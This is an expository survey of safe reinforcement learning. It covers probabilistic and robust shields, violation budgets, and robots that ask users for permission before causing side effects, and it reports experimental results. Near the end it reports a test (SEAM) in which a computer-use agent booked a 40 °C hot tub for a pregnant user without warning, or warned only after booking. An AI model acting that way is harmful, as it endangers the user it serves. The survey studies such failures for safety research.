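|---|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidable risk | 0 | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% |
| Threshold on each action | 0 | 2.0% | 0.125 | 73.5% |
| Loosened after each run | 0.100 | 20.4% | 0.125 | 93.6% |

With a risk limit of 0.2, the agent was already safe enough, so an ideal shield would have blocked nothing, and the new shield came closest to this. With a limit of 0.1, the new shield allowed risk up to the limit, while the older shields allowed no risk. But with a limit of 0.05, all three allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. The new shield also requires the exact value of every transition probability to calculate what the most dangerous permitted policy would do.

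### When the odds are unknown

A robot on unfamiliar ice must use past moves to estimate its chance of slipping. An interval MDP represents the uncertainty in this estimate by giving each transition probability as a range. A robust MDP is more general because it allows any set of probability distributions over the next state for each action. Safety calculations then usually use the worst distribution in each set.

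The ranges narrow with more data. If a robot slips 20 times in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of slipping is about 13% to 29%, using the standard Clopper–Pearson method. With 200 slips in 1,000 attempts, the interval is about 18% to 23%.

The ranges must be much wider to give confidence about the whole map at once. A grid of 225 cells with five actions has 253,125 possible transitions, counting every action from every cell to every cell. If the 5% chance of error has to cover all of them, a transition that never occurred in 100 attempts could still have a probability of about 15%, compared with under 4% if it were the only one considered.

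When an action's risk is known only as a range, a shield can use either end of it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30%, with a limit of 20%. A cautious shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it. If the true risk is 12%, the cautious shield has blocked an action that was within the limit, and if it is 28%, the optimistic shield has allowed one that was over it.

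The choice between a cautious and an optimistic shield depends partly on where the data come from. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cautious shield from a fixed set of past records. An agent that collects data as it goes has more reason to be optimistic, because trying an action will narrow the range.

### A violation budget

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine caution about unknown probabilities with a limit on the whole run. Their agent carries a violation budget, which is the probability of breaking the safety rule that it may still use up. (Unlike the cost budgets of constrained MDPs, it goes down or up during the run as the agent's luck turns out.)

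With each action, the agent declares a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the move if two conditions hold. Each declared budget must be at least the lowest risk the agent could achieve from that state under the worst probabilities in the ranges. The average budget after the move, also under the worst probabilities, must not exceed the agent's current budget.

Suppose the robot on the ice grid knows only that its chance of slipping is between 5% and 15%. The lowest risk it can guarantee is 0.15 from the lower ice and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 from the upper ice. With a risk budget of 0.05 for the run, it may drive onto the upper ice. It can then continue right with a budget of up to 0.33 if it slides to the lower ice and 0 if it reaches the goal, since 0.15 × 0.33 is just under 0.05. With a budget of only 0.02 for the run, the shield sends the robot around by row 1 until more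 data lower the top of the range to about 14%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it permits stays within the limit for all the probabilities in the ranges. They also prove that it is optimal, meaning that for any policy that is safe under all those probabilities, the shield permits one that earns just as much reward. If the risks in the shield's calculation are slightly too high, the agent may lose some reward, and a second theorem bounds this loss.

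This is consistent with the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues because the agent here has to provide more information. Before chance sends it to a fork, it must divide its budget of 0.5 between the two forks. If it assigns 1 to the left fork, it has to assign 0 to the right, and the record of that decision distinguishes policies that would look the same from the choice at the left fork alone.

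The guarantees hold for the real world only if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. To learn these ranges, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume access to either earlier data or a simulator, and their experiments use a simulator that can try every action in every state. In one version, the agent was told which transitions were possible. In another, it was told only the minimum probability of any possible transition, which it needed because no amount of data could otherwise rule out a very rare slide into a pit.

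Tests of the shields covered three kinds of task, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and 95% confidence in the ranges as a whole.

- On a 15-by-15 grid with bombs, each move failed with probability 0.1 except on medical cells. The agent had to avoid the bombs for the whole episode with probability at least 0.5. A variant allowed it to touch a bomb if it soon reached a medical cell and stayed there for a further step, which it had to manage with probability at least 0.99.
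- On a 7-by-10 Pac-Man map, the agent collected coins and had to avoid a ghost with probability at least 0.95. In a slippery version, the required probability was 0.5.
- A media-streaming agent had to keep its buffer from running empty without overusing its fast connection.

The robust shields met the required probability in these tests. Comparison shields, which treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, often earned more reward but frequently broke the safety requirement when there were few or moderately many samples. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. With too little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide, as in slippery Pac-Man, that no shield could meet the requirement and the agent couldn't start.

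These experiments give better evidence of the danger of trusting raw frequencies than of the exact level of safety, which the theorem supports more strongly. The researchers checked safety on 15 episodes at a time, with three training runs per setting. An agent that met the ghost in 10% of episodes, twice the permitted rate, would get through 15 episodes without meeting it about one time in five.

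The main practical obstacle is collecting the data needed to build the shield. At 20,000 samples per action, the bomb grid requires up to 22.5 million simulated moves, including moves onto the bombs. The guarantee doesn't cover these moves because it applies only to the agent's learning once the shield exists.

### A shield that improves as the agent learns

Brorholt and colleagues study the case where the agent has no simulator to practise in and mistakes count from the start. Their agent has to collect its data in the real environment while a shield based on the same data restricts its actions. The two methods therefore make quite different assumptions.

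| | Brorholt and colleagues | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Known states and possible transitions, unknown probabilities | Possible transitions known, or a minimum probability known |
| Data | None at first, then whatever the agent meets | Enough samples of every action in every state |
| Simulator | None that can start from a chosen state | Needed to sample everywhere, unless earlier data exist |
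| Guarantee | None for the whole run | Limit on the whole run, if the ranges are right |

The agent begins every episode in the same place and counts where each action takes it. After every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm turns the counts into new ranges and calculates a new cautious shield. The shield allows actions whose risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action meets that limit, it allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. In 5% of its steps, the agent ignores the shield and takes a random action.

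Brorholt and colleagues compared 21 settings, with 100 training runs for each. Their five simulated worlds had between 202 and 2,000 states. In one, an aircraft must keep its distance from another aircraft. In the antlion world, an ant walks around a predator and may slip towards it. The sinkholes world has several goals and holes. The crossroads world has a safe road and a dangerous one with a higher reward. In the gravity world, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in.

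In most of these worlds, the agent broke the safety rule about as often during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes in the aircraft world, 4.5% with the antlion, 3.6% with sinkholes, 3.9% with gravity and none at the crossroads. Without a shield, the figure was 40.1% at the crossroads and 99.2% with gravity, even though the agent lost points for every violation.

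The aircraft result is above 5% because the threshold applies to each action, and this shield seldom found an action that met it. The other plane moves at random, so learning its behavior takes more data than learning about a fixed hole. In the gravity world, the learned shield made the agent safe but reduced its average reward to 8.27, compared with 19.86 with a shield that used the true probabilities and 30.35 without a shield.

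The horizon had a large effect in two of the worlds.

| Horizon | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The danger at the crossroads comes late, and the shield had no effect on the agent's choice of road at any horizon up to 75. At a horizon of 100, it kept the agent off the dangerous road entirely. A designer who doesn't know how far away the hazards are could easily pick a horizon that gives no protection.

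Recalculating the shield more often did not reliably help. In the gravity world, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 8.2% to zero, but also lowered the agent's average reward from 12.92 to −2.32. With the antlion, more frequent updates raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 9.7% and lowered the average reward from 6.06 to −10.74.

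### Moves the agent never gets to test

A strict shield can stop an agent from collecting the data that would show the shield is too strict. Brorholt and colleagues' algorithm estimates each action in each state separately, so the agent can learn about a blocked move only by making it. An untried move has a wide range of possible risks, so its worst-case risk is high, and the shield treats it like a move that has often ended badly.

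Once the shield allowed one route, the agent kept using it. The ranges for that route narrowed, which made it look even safer compared with the others. In the aircraft world, this sometimes kept the agent on a mediocre route when a safer one may have existed, so cautious shields didn't always produce safer policies than optimistic ones.

To keep the agent exploring, the researchers let its random moves ignore the shield. When they restricted those moves to permitted actions as well, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new. It then missed better routes with the antlion and in the gravity world, but in some other worlds the restriction made no significant difference to the reward.

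The remedy weakens the shield's protection. If 5% of steps ignore the shield, a trip of 20 steps has a 64% chance of including at least one such step, and the agent may randomly choose a move already known to be deadly. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring moves with little data, so that the risks at least yield more information, or starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later. Either might suit a mower that its owner can pull out of the mud, but a rover on Mars could be lost on its first risky move.

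Heck and colleagues' shield can loosen without the agent trying any forbidden moves because the probabilities are known from the start, and the agent's requests only affect how the permitted risk is used. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the dangerous moves in a simulator. A robot with neither an exact model nor a simulator would need evidence about a blocked cell without entering it. If a shield's ranges accounted for how similar two patches of ice are, as SafeMDP does with slopes, the robot could learn about the blocked patch by driving over a permitted one. Both learned shields keep separate counts for each cell, so even a thousand safe crossings of one patch don't narrow the range for the next.

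## Asking a person which cells may be changed

A robot can learn about some blocked cells by asking someone who knows, without entering them. The robot that Zhang and colleagues study is uncertain only about its user's wishes, so it changes nothing without permission.

The default is this strict because a user's silence about an object is hard to interpret. Users rarely have the time, patience or foresight to list everything a robot may touch, and they may wrongly assume that it has common sense about cats and vases. If a user hasn't mentioned the vase, it may not matter, or the user may never have imagined the robot going near it. The robot can't tell which, and leaving the vase alone avoids the risk of breaking one that matters.

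The default can leave the robot with a needlessly long route or no route at all. Suppose the unknown cells in the two-route grid are patches that the owner may have sown, and that the owner would allow the robot onto each with probability 0.95. Without asking, the robot has to take the eight-move detour. The straight route crosses both patches, so the robot needs permission for both. It should ask about column 2 first, and about column 4 only if the answer is yes. This takes 1.95 questions on average and opens the straight route with probability 0.9025.

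### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang and colleagues' main example is an office where a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. The other routes go through an open door, past some boxes and through a second door, which is closed. The boxes may contain something fragile. The user knows what is in them, but the robot doesn't.

A feature is one part of the description of the world, such as the robot's position, the state of a door or the cleanliness of a carpet. The robot sorts the features into three groups.

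- Free features are those it knows it may change, such as its own position and the switch.
- Locked features are those it knows it must never change, such as a vase that the user has told it not to knock over.
- Unknown features are those it has not been told about. In the office, these are the carpet, the boxes and the doors.

The user classes every feature as either free or locked. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot's knowledge is incomplete but never wrong, so every feature it classes as free really is free.

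When it plans, the robot treats unknown features as though they were locked. The plan comes from a linear program like the one for constrained MDPs, with *y*(*s*, *a*) again standing for occupancy, this time with later steps discounted by γ. The version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 is:

maximise Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) · *y*(*s*, *a*)

subject to

Σₐ *y*(*s*′, *a*) = *b*(*s*′) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *y*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s*′,

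Σ *y*(*s*, *a*) ≥ δ, summed over the goal states,

*y*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every state *s* in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

The first constraint is the same balance as before, apart from the discount. The second requires the robot to reach its goal, because otherwise it could avoid breaking any rule by never moving. The third forbids side effects. Once a carpet is dirty, it is dirty in every later state, and the program rules out all of those states. It even forbids opening a door and closing it again, because the robot has to pass through a state in which the door is open.

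If the user allows a change, the robot moves that feature to the free group and solves the program again with fewer forbidden states. A route over carpets therefore counts as safe only when the robot knows it is allowed to dirty every carpet along the way.

Listing every feature makes the program large. A six-by-six grid with ten carpets, each clean or dirty, has up to 36 × 2¹⁰ = 36,864 combinations of position and carpet states, before counting the switch.

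### Which features are worth asking about

Asking about every unknown feature would eventually show which ones may be changed, but Zhang and colleagues reject this as "unbearably tedious to the user". Many of the answers would make no difference, since a box in a far corner doesn't matter if no sensible route passes it.

To find the relevant features, the robot considers each way the person's answers could divide the unknown features into free and locked. For each division, it computes the best policy that leaves the locked features unchanged. A policy that is best for at least one division is called a dominating policy, and a feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy would change it. The office has four dominating policies.

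| Route | Unknown features it changes | When it is the best route |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | carpet free |
| Moving box 1 | box 1, door 2 | carpet locked, box 1 and door 2 free |
| Moving box 2 | box 2, door 2 | carpet and box 1 locked, box 2 and door 2 free |
| Around the boxes | door 2 | carpet and both boxes locked, door 2 free |

Box 3 and door 3 appear nowhere in the table, so the robot never needs to ask about them. The table also shows that asking about box 1 is pointless unless the robot is allowed to open door 2.

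Solving the program for every possible division would take too long, as *n* unknown features have 2ⁿ divisions. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, DomPolicies, builds the list step by step. It first assumes that nothing is locked and finds the carpet route. It then locks the carpet and finds the route past box 1, which adds box 1 and door 2 to the relevant features. It continues until locking further combinations reveals nothing new. It skips any combination whose answer it can already infer. For instance, if the carpet is free, the carpet route is best whatever else is locked. In the office, this leaves five of the sixteen combinations of relevant features to solve. The worst case is still exponential, but in the number of relevant features, which is often much smaller than the number of unknown ones.

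### One question to improve a safe route

In the 2018 paper, the robot already has a safe route and may interrupt its user once, with a question about at most *k* features. With *k* = 2 it could ask, "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?", and the user might allow it to move only Box 1. The robot tries to pick the question that will help it most, without knowing how likely each answer is.

Zhang and colleagues choose the question by minimax regret. Let *u*(*q*, *C*) be the value of the best route the robot can safely take after asking question *q*, if *C* is the set of features that are really free. The regret of asking *q* instead of *q*′ is *u*(*q*′, *C*) − *u*(*q*, *C*). The maximum regret of *q* is its largest regret over all alternatives *q*′ and all sets *C*. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

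A small example, with costs from Zhang and colleagues' slides, shows how this differs from asking about the best route. Suppose the robot has four routes to the switch.

| Carpets the route dirties | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 only | 1 |
| 3 only | 10 |
| none | 20 |

With *k* = 2, asking about carpets 1 and 3 is better than asking about carpets 1 and 2, even though carpets 1 and 2 make up the lowest-cost route. If the robot asks about carpets 1 and 3, its maximum regret is 1, which occurs when carpets 1 and 2 are both free and its cost is 1 instead of 0. If it asks about carpets 1 and 2, its maximum regret is 10, which occurs when only carpet 3 is free. The robot then gets two refusals and its cost is 20, when a question that included carpet 3 would have reduced the cost to 10. Asking about carpets 2 and 3 could leave the robot with a cost of 20, because permission for carpet 2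 doesn't help without permission for carpet 1.

Checking every question quickly becomes slow. Ten relevant features allow 210 different four-feature questions, and each requires a search for its worst case. The 2018 algorithm, MMRQ-*k*, starts with one question and finds the route that gives it its maximum regret. It adds the features on that route to a list and then considers other questions formed from the list. It can stop once the maximum-regret routes add no new features. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best question from such a list is the best overall. The algorithm also skips a question if it covers no more of a known maximum-regret route than a question already checked, since the skipped question cannot have a smaller maximum regret.

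They tested the method on six-by-six grids with ten carpets at random positions, over 1,500 trials. The robot could move up, right or diagonally between the two. Each cell of bare floor carried a random penalty between 0 and 1 and carpet carried none, so permission to cross carpet could improve the robot's route. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. MMRQ-*k* matched an exhaustive search wherever the two were compared and was much faster as *k* grew. A greedy method, which builds its question by repeatedly adding the features of the route with the highest regret, often did well with small questions but fell behind with larger ones. It fell furthest short of the best question when it could ask about four of ten relevant features. When the robot could ask about nearly all the features, the methods performed about equally well.

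Minimax regret suits a robot that knows nothing about its user's preferences, but it can give a lot of weight to an unlikely answer. Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which the user allowed each change with a known probability. Their method beat the greedy method except when that probability was close to 0 or 1.

### Finding a first safe route, or proving there is none

The 2018 method starts from a safe route and improves on it, so it cannot be used if every route to the switch crosses a carpet. In the 2020 paper, which covers this case, the robot asks about one feature at a time and chooses each question based on the earlier answers. It stops when it has a safe route or can prove that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user that it cannot reach the goal safely. The robot has a probability that each unknown feature is free, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on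 average.

In the paper's worked example, a robot can reach its switch by two routes. Both cross carpet 1, then the upper route crosses carpet 2 and the lower route crosses carpet 3. A fourth carpet lies on neither route, so the robot can ignore it. Carpet 1 is free with probability 0.5, and carpets 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6.

An obvious approach is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask about its likeliest feature. Each route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the robot picks one, say the upper, and asks about carpet 2. If the answer is yes, it asks about carpet 1, which decides the matter either way. If the answer is no, it turns to the lower route and asks about carpet 3. A second no proves that no safe route exists, while a yes means that it still has to ask about carpet 1. The average number of questions is

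0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24.

If the robot asks about the shared carpet first, a refusal rules out both routes at once. If the user says yes, the robot asks about carpet 2 and, if refused, about carpet 3. The average is now

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7,

which is the lowest possible for this layout. The first approach does worse because it delays the question on which everything depends. If carpet 1 is locked, the robot wastes at least one question, and sometimes two, before it finds out.

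### Two set-cover problems

A set-cover problem involves choosing as few elements as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues found that reaching each of the robot's two possible outcomes is a set-cover problem.

To prove that no safe route exists, the robot must find a locked feature on every dominating route. In the example, the routes give the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}. If carpet 1 is locked, it covers both sets by itself. Otherwise, the robot must find that both carpets 2 and 3 are locked.

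To show that a safe route exists, the robot uses what the paper calls irreducible infeasible sets. Each is a minimal set of features that would block every route if they were all locked, so freeing any one of them would open a route. Here the sets are {1} and {2, 3}. The robot can be sure a safe route exists once it knows that carpet 1 and at least one of carpets 2 and 3 are free, because every set then contains a free feature.

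These problems differ from ordinary set cover because the robot can't decide whether a feature is free or locked. It can only ask. The paper's simpler method gives each possible question a score,

P(free) × (share of remaining blocking sets that contain the feature) + P(locked) × (share of remaining routes that contain it),

and asks the question with the highest score. Carpet 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Carpets 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot therefore asks about carpet 1 first, which is the best choice.

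Zhang and colleagues give some theoretical support for choosing questions one at a time in this way. They prove that asking about a feature later never increases the average number of sets it covers. For problems with this property, always taking the largest immediate gain is known to come close to the best plan. But that result applies only when the robot already knows which of the two collections it can cover, which is what the questions are meant to find out. The paper therefore gives no general bound on how many unnecessary questions the robot may ask when it uses the combined score.

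A change in the probabilities shows how the simple score can go wrong. Let carpet 1 be free with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1 each. Carpet 1 scores 0.55 and the others 0.5, so the robot again starts with carpet 1. It will probably hear yes, which settles very little, as both of the remaining carpets are probably locked. The average comes to

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.71.

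A safe route exists here with a probability of only about 0.17, so it makes more sense to try to prove that there is none. The robot asks about carpet 2 first. If it is locked, as is likely, the robot asks about carpet 3, and two refusals finish the job. It needs a question about carpet 1 only if one of the others turns out to be free. This takes

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3) = 2.09

questions on average.

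The paper's second method finds this order by estimating how many questions will remain after each possible answer. For each of the two outcomes that could follow an answer, it divides the number of sets still uncovered by the largest number that a single question can be expected to cover, then multiplies the result by the probability of that outcome. It adds the two results and averages the totals over the possible answers. In the second example, this gives about 3.3 further questions after starting with carpet 1 and about 1.2 after starting with carpet 2. The estimates are rough, since the true averages are 1.71 and 1.09, but they put the two questions in the right order.

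The paper's formula for the blocking sets is less reliable than the idea behind it, because it lists only the sets that share exactly one feature with every route. That works in this example, but it fails when the three possible routes change features 1 and 2, features 2 and 3, and features 1 and 3. Locking any two features blocks all three routes, yet no set shares exactly one feature with each. The list is then empty, which the method treats as proof that a safe route exists, so the robot would stop asking too early. It would not damage anything, because the linear program would find no permitted route.

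Because the approach separates asking from acting, a badly chosen question wastes the user's time or leaves the robot with a longer route, but the robot still changes only what it has permission to change. Designers can therefore choose questions with heuristics without weakening the guarantee.

### Tests with simulated users

The main experiments in the 2020 paper used six-by-six grids with five walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, all placed at random. The robot started in the bottom-left corner and had to turn off a switch in the top-right corner. Each carpet's probability of being free was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each data point was the average of 200 trials.

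Both of the paper's methods asked nearly as few questions as an exact method that plans for every possible sequence of answers. The exact method has to consider up to 3ⁿ situations for *n* relevant features (about 4.8 million for 14 features), because each feature may be free, locked or still unknown. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than the two approximate methods. The method that estimates the remaining questions came closer to the optimum than the simple score and took only slightly longer to compute.

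Zhang and colleagues then fixed the number of carpets at 14 and varied how permissive the user was. Methods that looked only for a safe route did well when most carpets were free, and methods that looked only for a proof that none existed did well when most were locked. The two combined methods stayed close to the optimum throughout. Another approach, which picked the question most likely to make the outcome clearer, had seemed competitive in the first experiment but did much worse here for some kinds of user.

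The exact method was impractical on ten-by-ten grids with 40 carpets and 20 walls, so the robot spent five seconds listing routes and blocking sets, chose its question from the incomplete lists, and used the linear program to check whether it had finished. The benchmark was an imaginary robot that already knew all the answers and asked only the questions needed to establish the outcome. The method that estimates remaining questions again came closest to this benchmark.

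These results are good evidence that the robot can choose its questions well with a reasonable amount of computation. They don't show how the method would work with people, because the "user" in every trial was a program that answered immediately and never made a mistake. The robot also knew the exact probability that each carpet was free, and the answers were independent of each other. A real user who minds one muddy carpet probably minds the others too, and a robot that knew this could ask fewer questions than one that treated the carpets as independent.

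Researchers in this area often test their methods without people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of methods published between 2012 and 2024 that learn from people's preferences. The review found that fewer than half of these methods had been tested on people other than their authors.

### Learning a rule from yes-or-no answers

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the robot learns nothing about other carpets from an answer about one. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, let the robot generalise from each answer. Their robot doesn't know where its moves lead either. Their example is a cleaning robot that has to learn to vacuum a house without rolling down the stairs, running over electrical cords or sucking up the owner's belongings.

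The robot can ask a person whether an action in a given situation is safe, and the theory assumes that the person's answers are always right. The robot may ask only between episodes, and only about situations it has already seen. It starts with a set of candidate safety rules and assumes that one of them is correct. It also knows one safe policy, such as not moving.

Suppose the candidate rules all have the form "moving is safe at more than *x* centimetres from the stairs", with different values of *x*. If the owner has said that 100 centimetres is safe and 20 is not, the remaining rules disagree about the distances in between, which Bennett and colleagues call the region of disagreement. If the owner then says that 60 centimetres is safe, everything from 60 to 100 must be safe too. The robot could have learned from a measurement how close it was to the limit, as with the readings in SafeMDP,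 but a yes or no doesn't show where in the remaining gap the limit lies.

The simplest way to use such answers would be to pursue the task, fall back on the safe policy whenever the rules disagree, and ask about that situation afterwards. Bennett and colleagues found no way to guarantee that this would settle the important disagreements, or to limit the number of questions. Their algorithm, SABRE, instead looks for disagreements deliberately.

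1. It lists the policies that all remaining rules agree are safe.
2. Among these, it finds the policy that most often brings the robot to situations where the rules disagree about some action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this if it gets a reward for every such situation.
3. The robot follows this policy for a number of episodes, then asks about the disputed actions and discards the rules that the answers contradict.
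4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, it updates the list of safe policies and starts again. At the end, it finds the listed policy that does best at the actual task.

The robot can reach a cell where the safety of an action is disputed without risk, because reaching a cell is safe if every action on the way there was safe. It is not yet allowed to take the disputed action.

If the assumptions hold, the robot is certain never to take an unsafe action, and with high probability its final policy is within a chosen margin ε of the best safe one. As ε shrinks, the bound on questions grows much more slowly than the bound on episodes. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound on episodes by at least ten but only doubles the bound on questions, ignoring smaller terms.

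Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in one small artificial world with five steps per episode. The robot could take a path with high rewards and learn about safety slowly, or take one with low rewards and learn quickly. SABRE started on the low-reward path and then switched. Over 7,000 episodes, repeated five times, it took no unsafe actions and ended with nearly the highest possible reward. It needed answers for about 0.2% of the situations and actions it met. An ordinary algorithm reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions while learning. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and it shows little more than that the algorithm behaves as the theorem predicts.

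The guarantee fails if none of the candidate rules is correct. In the stairs example, the robot would learn a safe distance and then drive over an electrical cord two metres from the stairs without asking, because all its candidate rules would allow it. Zhang and colleagues' robot avoids this mistake because it never takes permission for one feature as permission for another, but it has to ask more questions.

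*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) also uses yes-or-no answers and unknown, random moves, but it doesn't require a known safe policy for every state. Its algorithm estimates how each action will affect safety later in the episode and takes only actions that pass a cautious test. In exchange, it guarantees safety with high probability rather than certainty, and it relies on a particular statistical model of what makes an action safe.

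### Choosing where and how to ask

Researchers in 2026 have focused more on the person who answers. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) lets a robot choose both what to ask about and how to ask. The robot can ask for approval of an action, a choice between two actions, a correction or a demonstration. It groups similar situations and asks most often in the groups where its predictions have differed most from the person's answers. It then chooses a form of question based on how much information it expects to gain, how much effort the person would need to make and how likely they are to reply.

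Thirty people, aged 18 to 72, used the method to train a robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting objects on a table. Each person tried four versions. The penalty was 5 points for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one. Participants also rated their workload from 1 to 7.

| Version | Average penalty | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses both situation and form | 3.83 | 2.34 |
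| Earlier method that adapts the form to the user's reliability | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Asks only for demonstrations | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Chooses the form, but asks in random situations | 11.55 | 2.26 |

The large difference between the first and last rows suggests that where the robot asks matters a good deal. The advantage over the earlier method is less certain, because the 3.83 has a standard error of 1.21. The workload results are weaker still, since the full method's rating was not significantly lower than any other, and users found being asked in random situations slightly less demanding. Of the forms of question, approval was the easiest for users but gave the robot the least information.

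This robot starts by assuming that every action is harmless, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues' robot assumes. It learns penalties from the answers and weighs them against finishing the task, so it can still cause side effects after training, as the remaining 3.83 points show. But it can start work at once and doesn't need to predict every side effect in advance.

Another way to help users is to explain what the robot is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a robot that identifies which features its training demonstrations covered poorly, names one in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address it. In a study with a real robot arm, the poorly covered feature was a person in one task and a laptop in the other. The paper compared these explanations with requests that gave no context and with requests made after the robot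 showed its current behaviour. The targeted requests helped the robot learn what people wanted significantly better than random questions or passively collected data.

### Tired, mistaken and absent users

Minimising the number of questions only roughly minimises the burden on the user, because some questions are more tiring than others and their timing matters. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared feedback that people volunteered while working beside a robot with feedback the system requested. People volunteered fewer comments, but these were more informative and more sensitive to safety violations. Answering a prompt made people turn from their physical task to a screen. Volunteered feedback can't replace asking for permission, though, because people usually object to a change, such as mud on a carpet, after they have seen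 it.

Frequent requests may also make the answers worse. In a forum post titled *"Ask Every Time" is the opposite of safe*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complains that people who have to click "Run" fifty times stop reading what they approve. The post recommends a list of commands the tool may always run, much like a set of free features. This is one person's opinion, but it points to a weakness in Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, which holds only if the tenth answer is as careful as the first.

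People may be happier to answer when the stakes are high. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, proposes that people's wish for control depends more on a task's risk than on its complexity. Sorting medicine bottles, for instance, is simple, but a mistake could be serious. Zhang and colleagues' methods count every question equally, whether it is about a doormat or an heirloom rug.

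Mistaken answers are a more serious problem. A wrong refusal makes the robot take a longer route or give up, but if the user wrongly agrees, the robot does the damage and cannot detect the mistake from its model. If 5% of permissions are mistakes, independently of each other, a route that relies on four permissions has a 19% chance of changing something the user wanted left alone. A robot that asks as little as possible also never repeats a question, so it cannot notice contradictory answers. *Adaptive querying* likewise assumes accurate answers and acknowledges that biased feedback can mislead the robot.

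Some answers are wrong only because the question is too simple to allow for conditions. A user might accept one dirty carpet but not five, or accept open doors inside the house as long as the front door stays shut. Zhang and colleagues recognise such conditions. A robot could treat each combination as a separate feature, but the number of features would grow quickly. Their model also assumes that the user and the robot mean the same thing by "box 2".

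A robot can't ask about a side effect that it doesn't foresee. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out that a plan can have real-world effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. If the robot's model leaves out the mud on its wheels, the robot won't identify the carpet as a relevant feature or ask the user about it.

An agent that has to decide for itself when to ask can also foresee a harm and still not ask. *SEAM* (2026) tested AI agents that operate computers for their users. In one task, an agent had to book a spa session for a woman who was 22 weeks pregnant, and the session turned out to be in a 40 °C hot tub. One model stopped and asked the user what to do under one setting. With its reasoning turned off, it booked the session without comment in one version of the task and mentioned the danger only after booking in another. *Small agents should know what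 their tools do* (2026) trained small tool-using agents on examples of actions to avoid, but none of the trained versions learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. Zhang and colleagues' robot doesn't depend on such judgement, because its planner excludes every unapproved change before the robot moves.

If nobody is there to answer, that robot follows a safe route if it has one and otherwise waits. Waiting does little harm in an office at night, but it may do a lot if the switch controls a leaking pipe. The model cannot account for this difference because no reward, however large, can justify changing an unknown feature. SABRE is more convenient for a busy owner because it asks its questions at the end of an episode, but it then needs many episodes.

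Some designers tell an agent to quit in such cases. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) instructed language-model agents to quit if they could not rule out bad consequences for any available action, or if they needed more information to act safely. It found that selective quitting made the agents safer. These agents had to judge whether a safe action remained, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot stops only once it has proved that none of its routes is allowed. The robot can then report which locked features block its routes, and the user can decide whether to let it dirty the carpet to reach the switch.

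## How different safety standards judge the same route

Two owners can agree on every probability in the two-route grid and still send their robots by different routes, because they mean different things by "safe". One may require certainty that no harm will happen, while another may accept harm if it is unlikely enough or if the average amount is small. A robot on the straight route has a 0.9025 probability of meeting no unsafe cell.

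| Standard | Straight route | May the robot take it? |
|---|---|---|
| No risk at all | 9.75% risk | No |
| At most 5% risk per move | 5% at each unknown cell | Yes |
| At most 5% risk per run | 9.75% | No |
| At most 10% risk per run | 9.75% | Yes |
| At most 0.05 unsafe entries per run on average | 0.10 | On half its runs, by coin toss |
| At most 0.10 unsafe entries per run on average | 0.10 | Yes |

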